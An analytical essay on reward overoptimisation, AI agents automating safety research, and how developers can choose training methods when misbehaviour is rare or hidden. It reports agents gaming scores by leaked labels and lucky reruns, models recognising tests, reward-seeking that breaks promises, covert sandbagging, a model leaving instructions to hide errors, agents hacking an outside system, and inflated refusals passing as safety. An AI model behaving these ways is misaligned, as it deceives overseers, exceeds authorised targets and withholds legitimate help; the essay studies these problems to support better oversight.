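A project can have several of these problems at once, and they need different remedies. Rerunning the winning method on new seeds shows whether its score was due to luck, but it won't reveal a reward that scores long answers too highly, because that error recurs on every seed.

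### How much of a high score is real?

Regressional failure is unavoidable, because every practical score contains some error. Suppose a method's score is its true quality plus an error, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and neither depends on the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that on average

true gain = lead in score × V_goal/(V_goal + V_error)

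where V_goal and V_error are the variances of the true quality and the error. If the two are equally variable, the fraction is ½. A method that scores 3 units above average is then, on average, 1.5 units better, and the error accounts for the other 1.5. If each has a standard deviation of 1, about one method in 60 scores that high, and there is only about a 2% chance that a method with that score is really worse than average.

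Searching harder still helps under these assumptions. A lead of 6 would imply a true gain of only 3, but the top-scoring method would still be the best choice.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a method scores 10 units above average, and true gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is also normal with the same standard deviation, a true gain of 5 and an error of 5 are about 70 billion times as likely as no gain and an error of 10. But if the probability of a large error x falls only as 1/x⁴, no gain and an error of 10 are about 17,000 times as likely as a gain of 5 and an error of 5. The expected true gain at a large score m is then roughly 4/m, which is 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.1 at a score of 40. With normal errors, it would be 5 and 20.

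Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved in general that when the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the expected true gain back to zero. When the error has a light tail and the goal has no upper limit, the true gain keeps growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

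Software bugs can produce errors with heavy tails. The leak in Sengupta's experiment, which gave the network access to the next token, was a rare error that raised the score more than any real improvement. Learned rewards may be safer, since the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. In that example, optimising the measure makes the true value collapse, and the collapse is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail alone does not make a measure safe to optimise.

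### Training against a learned reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising too much in the second step. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This model labelled the training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models, while checking those answers with the large one.

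The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers simply picked the best of n answers, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is zero. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results with up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000.

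The regression formula can't produce a fall in the true score, so another kind of failure must be involved. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence for protection, but it had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

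The same pattern appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), and correcting for answer length did not eliminate it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model in rounds reduces the problem, but the improvement starts to level off after three rounds. Not every flawed reward produces a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers perfectly.

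Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a developer. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M), the formula fitted the dependence on data well, though log M without the square root fitted nearly as well. Over that 500-fold range, √log M rose only from 2.5 to 3.6. A developer should therefore let K grow with log M, because a lower limit leaves information in the data unused and a higher one allows optimisation that the data can't support.

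Many developers now use a language model as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them when a fixed AI judge accepted their solutions. The judge did not see the correct answers. The table shows results on 200 held-out problems for a model with 0.5 billion weights, before and after 150 training steps.

| Size of Qwen judge (weights) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
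|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but the model didn't solve more problems after training with any of them. Rewarding correct answers didn't measurably help this model either, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, however, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while none of the five judges tried with it produced a clear gain.

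Developers can't reliably choose a judge for training by its accuracy on a fixed test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a reference judge on existing stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, writing models trained with the judges that answered at once reached higher peak ratings from the same reference judge. The two types of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. A smaller check with another reference judge was inconclusive.

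### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment in April 2026 in which AI agents searched for training methods themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set the agents the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

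(result − weak model's score)/(score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a result of 70% would recover half the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and costing about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, and did better when each started from a different broad direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few ideas.

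The researchers then tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming tasks, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production system, the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the datasets that gave away answers, kept the luckiest runs, and used feedback from the scoring system to learn some of the hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to patch the environment, the agents found new ones. This is close to adversarial failure, which Gao and colleagues did not expect in 2022 because their models were too weak for it.

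The figure of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could request scores on the test data without limit, in effect using it as validation data. But luck and leaked labels can't easily explain why the best idea also worked on two other tasks. The search had found a real improvement, though its score exaggerated how widely that improvement would apply.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

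*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, used a measure that was harder for the agents to exploit. It covered ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

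The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test questions. They also knew that the researchers would use another benchmark for the final check, but not which one.

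On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results are much better evidence of generalisation than the April experiment provided, though even the larger models were small by current standards.

The number of benchmarks in the score seems to have been crucial. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the same method widened the distance by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%, respectively. Three larger teams each optimised one benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each team's best method barely changed the average score on the other tests.

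For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates its score. The comparison shows that many trials with feedback beat one careful proposal, but it gives little evidence of how the researchers would have done with the same feedback.

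Human directions did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. In another test, on jailbreaks, teams started with five different human ideas, but within about 20 attempts their methods were as similar to each other as the other teams' methods were.

### Did the search need explanations?

Supporters of measured selection can cite most of these results as evidence for their view. The agents needed a score, a budget and permission to keep trying, but nobody had to develop a theory of deception or weak supervision first. Experienced people could not improve on the directions the agents chose.

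In August, however, the agents began with a survey by other agents that recorded the idea behind each published method and when it should help. The runs with and without human directions both used this survey, so comparing them tested who should choose the starting point, not whether existing explanations were useful.

Agents also used explanations during the search. Wen and colleagues compared them with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best-scoring methods using only their scores. If a promising method fails because its gradients explode, evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach. An agent can find the exploding gradients in the training log, lower the learning rate and run the method again. In the team's development runs, agents with no fixed workflow also did better than agents with one, because they used a little compute to test a doubtful assumption before starting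 full training. These observations come from small trials that the team did not repeat at full scale, but they fit the case for causal understanding, because the log often contains the reason a run failed and the score does not.

Explanations would have been most useful when the April methods moved to new settings. The method that failed on programming relied on the strong model's initial judgements, which were much weaker there than on mathematics. The researchers traced the disappointing production result to a similar weakness, though they suspect a better way of asking the model might have fixed it. No one could have predicted either failure from the original score, but someone who knew what the methods depended on could have checked the initial judgements before the transfer.

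Search can produce some of the knowledge that controlled experimenters want, without needing a theory. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. When the agents were limited to ordinary fine-tuning on example answers but could choose the data almost freely, their best method closed 4.5% of the distance to a perfect score. Letting the model learn from the probabilities of a teacher version of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but the training objective clearly mattered more than the data.

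People can still understand the methods the agents invent. Wen and colleagues spent far less time checking them than inventing them would have taken. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and worry that science would then become "merely hill-climbing". In the August experiment, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it before seeing any result.

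### Choosing which experiment to run

A search with a limited budget depends on choosing informative trials. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. On eight research problems, a model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

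The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At an efficiency of 2.3, a model needs about 17 hours to match a score that took an expert 40 hours. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models were worse than the experts at recognising noise. The strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. An agent that doesn't check for noise can mistake a lucky result for an improvement and build its next method on it, and a longer search gives it more chances to do so.

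Efficiency also seemed to depend on having a clear score. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had seen the score. But working without a given score is closer to ordinary research, in which people have to work out what to measure.

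Causal understanding should let an agent predict an experiment's result before running it, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested that too. They gave models the description of an experiment, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and had them forecast its score. Repeating the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The latest models had closed about half of that gap. They therefore have more knowledge than trial and error alone would give them, but they still need to run most experiments.

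None of the 540 final methods that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the published literature. The human experts didn't invent any either, so this isn't evidence that people would have searched more boldly. *rTaste* (2026) reports a similar result for models prompted to propose small experiments based on recent papers. Most proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

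### Which safeguards worked?

In April, limiting how often agents could request a score barely helped unless the limit was about ten requests over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their requests and used the same tricks. Keeping the final test hidden worked much better. In TasteVal, models saw validation scores but not test scores, and an audit found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models. In the August experiment, file permissions protected the hidden benchmark, and monitors checked the agents' code before training.

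A later check flagged 39 of the 1,601 August methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In two thirds of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the flagged methods became a reported winner. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitors may do worse against agents that try harder.

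Checks for side effects had to be precise to work well. A model can look safer by refusing more requests, so in longer runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. In a run on a model with 32 billion weights, the top method scored 48.0 points but failed this check, while the best method that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, the search would have chosen a method that scored more than twice as high partly by making the model less helpful.

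The check on general ability in the main experiment was much weaker. It rejected a method only if a test score fell by too much to be due to chance, which in practice meant more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods' instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every winner passed. More test questions would have made the check stricter.

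Independent audits gave the best indication of how much of the search was worthwhile. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two unwanted behaviours. In each audit, one AI model invented conversations to provoke the behaviour, and a judge rated the responses from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
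| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Scores in the top half may differ mostly by luck, as the regression formula would suggest, or the real gains there may be too small for 100 audits per method to detect. Either way, a developer could have stopped the search early and lost little of the benefit.

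An audit is no longer an independent check once agents optimise for it. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using this type of audit as its score. The resulting model reached 65% after about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test. The result is more encouraging than April's failure on a production model, but a separate measure is needed to show how much of the gain would remain in ordinary use.

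### A trial of search with and without explanations

No experiment has yet isolated the value of explanations, because agents that read logs also read papers and may be better at programming than the simpler searches they are compared with. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of identical agents the same computing budget but different information. One group would see only final scores. The other would also see training logs, could run diagnostic tests, and would have to write down why its best methods worked.

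A third group would see only scores and the second group's explanations. A fourth would receive deliberately wrong explanations of the same length and style. The fourth group matters because any detailed suggestion might help by making a search more varied, as different starting directions did in April. If true and false explanations helped equally, the benefit would not come from their content.

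All the groups would submit their best methods before an outside team tested them on new datasets and on models ten times larger. The trial would need many research problems, because results in TasteVal varied far more between problems than between repeated attempts. If the methods found from scores alone did just as well in these tests, developers could work on better benchmarks and leave the explanations for later. If the group with true explanations did better only on the new datasets and larger models, explanations would be worth the effort mainly for developers who can't run the search on the data and model size they intend to use.

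## Choosing training methods for safety, where the outcome is hard to measure

The agents that improved ten safety benchmarks in August 2026 worked on faults that ordinary test questions can reveal, such as flattery and invented facts. Developers of the largest models also worry about behaviour that tests may never reveal. For example, a model might break into another company's computers once in 100,000 tasks, or only when nothing suggests that it is being tested. Choosing training methods by measured results is weakest for this kind of behaviour, because a method that prevents it can get the same score as one that only hides it.

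### Failures too rare to count

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The results can be used to compare models without a theory of why they behave differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

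A score of 0% doesn't show how rare the behaviour is, though. If a failure has probability p in each task, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would show no failures about 90% of the time. A developer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To compare a training method that produces this failure rate with one that halves it, the developer would need about 240,000 tasks per method for the expected difference in failure rates to equal two standard errors. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

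Developers can instead count how often agents cheat, a milder and more common fault. An agent cheats if, for instance, it passes a check without doing the task. In tests by Gray Swan, an AI security startup, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% over 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Even at 0.8%, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Gray Swan argues that cheating on small tasks is a sign of larger problems when more is at stake.

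That argument holds only if the small and large failures have a common cause, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests that they may not. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training environments they could find. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, the model cheated often but did no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such tests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Its cheating was therefore a better guide to its behaviour on graded tasks than to its behaviour elsewhere.

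### When a model recognises the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly showed a 0% misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Either training had worked very well or the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers investigated by steering the model, or changing its internal signals while it ran, to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of models including Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

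The problem has since grown. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo concluded the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Apollo's conclusion seems justified because a model is unlikely to recognise all tests equally often. A test for sabotage has to offer the model an unusual opportunity, which makes the test easier to recognise. If recognition were spread evenly over the tests, and the model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised one, the true rate of misbehaviour would be the observed rate divided by 1 − 0.411, or about 1.7 times as high, which is a modest correction.

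Models can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

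One training method might make models more honest, while another might make them better at recognising tests. Both would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, and the second might lower it further, so a developer who compares the methods by that rate could choose the second.

### Checking a model and training it to pass

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate training methods, and 10 of them produce sound models. A detector of misbehaviour passes every sound model and 20% of the others, so it would pass 28 models, 10 sound and 18 not. If the developer tries the methods in random order and keeps the first model that passes, that model has a 10/28, or 36%, chance of being sound. That is poor, but much better than the 10% chance without a detector.

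The result depends on what the developer does after a failure. The developer could discard the model and try an unrelated method, or revise the method and test again. Suppose each revision has a 2% chance of producing a sound model and a 20% chance of producing one that fools the detector. The developer could also train the model directly to pass the test, but then it might learn nothing else.

| What the developer does with models that fail | Share of passing models that are sound |
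|---|---|
| Discards them and tries unrelated methods | 36% |
| Revises the methods until every model passes | 17% |
| Trains the models to pass, and they learn only that | 10% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. It becomes less useful when its result influences what the developer does next, because it is easier to get a model that fools the detector than one that is sound. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a real form of this problem in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

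Keeping the detector for a final check is safer, but the 36% figure also depends on the methods succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all 100 methods work and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get a passing model, but it has only a 10% chance of being sound. Failures are more informative than the pass, because this detector never fails a sound model, so a single failure proves that none of the methods works. A developer should therefore report how many models failed before one passed.

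A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of passing models that are sound from 36% to 74% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would add nothing if both detectors passed the same unsound models. If fewer methods were sound, the share would fall. With one sound method in 100, about 21 models would pass a single detector, and only one of them would be sound.

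Training on a detector can still be the better choice. In the example, it is better if it makes more than 36 of the 100 models sound, even if every model then passes and the detector becomes useless as a check. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that researchers can learn to prevent misalignment by iterating or even training against detectors, and that this is more useful the more robust the detector is. The disagreement is therefore about how often training removes the fault rather than only the signs of it, which can't be determined from the same detector's scores.

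### Testing what drives the behaviour

Højmark and colleagues tried to measure a cause of behaviour instead. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it expects the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) to reward. A reward-seeking model and one that tries to do what its developer wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In an older example of different aims producing the same behaviour, a game-playing agent learned to run right because the coin it was rewarded for collecting was always at the right-hand end of the level.

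The way to distinguish them is to make the grader and the developer want different things. The researchers could not simply state a conflict in the prompt, because models sometimes recognised the trick and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. They changed what the model took to be true by fine-tuning it:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.
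2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

The measure is

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the other authority prefers it

Describing only one authority's preference had not worked, because models inferred the other authorities' preferences from it. For example, one model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style, and concluded that the leadership favoured it too.

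To test the measure, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified the authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, perhaps because that training was the least successful.

They then applied the measure to four saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, while the way they resolved conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then either break the promise or fail the task. The documents described either the grader as wanting the task finished and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

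| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what the documents had led it to expect. A developer who saw only the 9% result might have concluded that training had made the model more honest than the early version.

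The trend was mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the results come from a single training run. For the early version, both sets of documents also lowered the rate of broken promises well below the original level, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate. The measure did detect models that others had trained to cheat. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

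The technique lets developers compare training methods by a property that ordinary scores don't show. Measuring coding style alone took 36 fine-tuned copies for each version of o3, so the technique requires too much computation for a search over hundreds of methods.

### Why a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

Knowing that reward-seeking rose in o3 doesn't tell a developer how to prevent it. Two papers from late 2026 look for the cause with mathematics that biologists use to study natural selection. The Price equation relates the change in how common a trait is to its covariance with success. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, it reduces to

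change in trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Those answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and the rest earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54 and the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.032. After one round of selection, the trait's share rises by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 points, to 26%. This can happen even if the reward program has no rule about the trait.

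*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with GRPO on a small artificial policy that picks from a fixed list of actions. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the trait was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The equation closely matched both changes. When no action showed the trait, it could not spread.

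The equation requires the covariance at each step, which usually changes during training. A developer can therefore use it to see which pressure is driving a trait now, but can't use it to predict the trait at the end of a long run without a theory of how the covariance will change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework that separates the pressures on a trait, and tests it on a range of models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

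The framework predicts that, with compute fixed, training in more varied environments favours strategies that work in all of them, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates. With only one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced as often as reward-seeking. With 100 environments, each local trick gets about 100 updates, while reward-seeking can benefit from all 10,000.

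*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a simpler model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking increases the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Redwood Research also treats starting probabilities as important in its causal model of which motives training selects.

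If the prediction is right, it should strongly affect the choice of training method. When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add more varied training examples so that pursuing that goal stops earning reward. This would fix the agent that runs right, because developers could vary the coin's position. It would not fix a reward-seeking model, which does well wherever there is a grader, and it might make the problem worse.

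The o3 results are consistent with the prediction but don't test it, because the researchers compared versions from one run and did not vary the number of environments separately. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with the same total compute, then measuring the gap on tasks unlike any in those environments. If the gap were the same at all three numbers, developers could ignore the warning about variety.

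### Working without a full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. It now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that this work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Developers also need to find out why models have attacked real systems or covered up forbidden actions.

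Nanda and colleagues on the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recommends proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the problems researchers expect later. The team's main example was Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic's researchers could suppress the model's recognition of tests without first explaining the rest of the network.

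This is a controlled experiment in which the researcher changes a signal inside the finished network instead of part of its training. It is quick enough to use before a release, and it addresses a question that more test scores would not answer. But the researcher must first find the right signal. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may be sound, or it may recognise tests in some other way.

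Some of the best results for safety have also come from ordinary training and measurement. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the models' scores improved on more than 80% of over 50 alignment benchmarks. This is good evidence that useful behaviour can spread beyond the training tasks, but weaker evidence about rare or hidden failures, because a model that had only learned what such tests reward would also improve on many of them.

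OpenAI acknowledges that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, meaning to deliberately do worse on tests than it could, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". The pragmatic approach is the only one that can help with this year's models, but its tools don't yet justify confidence that a model is safe. Lindsey's team does not consider its own monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

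### Evidence that could change minds

People who disagree about whether to trust scores could test the question on models in which researchers have planted faults. They would train the models against one of ten detectors and check how well the other nine still worked. If the planted behaviour became rare and the nine still caught the remaining cases, supporters of measured selection could fairly say that training had removed most of the fault. If the behaviour continued but the nine no longer detected it, those supporters would have to accept that training had hidden it.

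Defenders of causal understanding would have to predict results before anyone trained the models, such as which of several reward schemes would produce the most reward-seeking. Their accuracy could then be compared with that of people who had only benchmark scores from earlier models. If their predictions were no more accurate, their explanations would be of little use for choosing methods, however well they described past runs. The pragmatists at Anthropic and Google DeepMind ask only that a tool find faults in real models that the usual tests miss.

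Some of this evidence may come from inside the companies. OpenAI has agreed to let six Apollo researchers study whether its training creates incentives for subversion, with access to reinforcement learning results and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Intermediate versions are worth studying because GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence is made public, so outsiders may be unable to check some of the findings.

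### Choosing methods that keep a model readable

Developers can also favour training methods that leave the outcome easier to measure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses major algorithmic advances before using them in training, both for safety and for monitorability, which is how well people or other programs can detect problems by watching a model. A method with better loss and speed could therefore still be the wrong choice if it made the model less safe or harder to monitor.

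One such method is opaque recurrence, in which a network feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing its reasoning in words. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thinks that scaling it up could make written reasoning useless for monitoring, according to Forkast. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that a monitor that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra. A developer comparing two architectures would need to test both kinds of monitoring, though a monitor that sees only actions can't detect a plan until the model has begun to carry it out.
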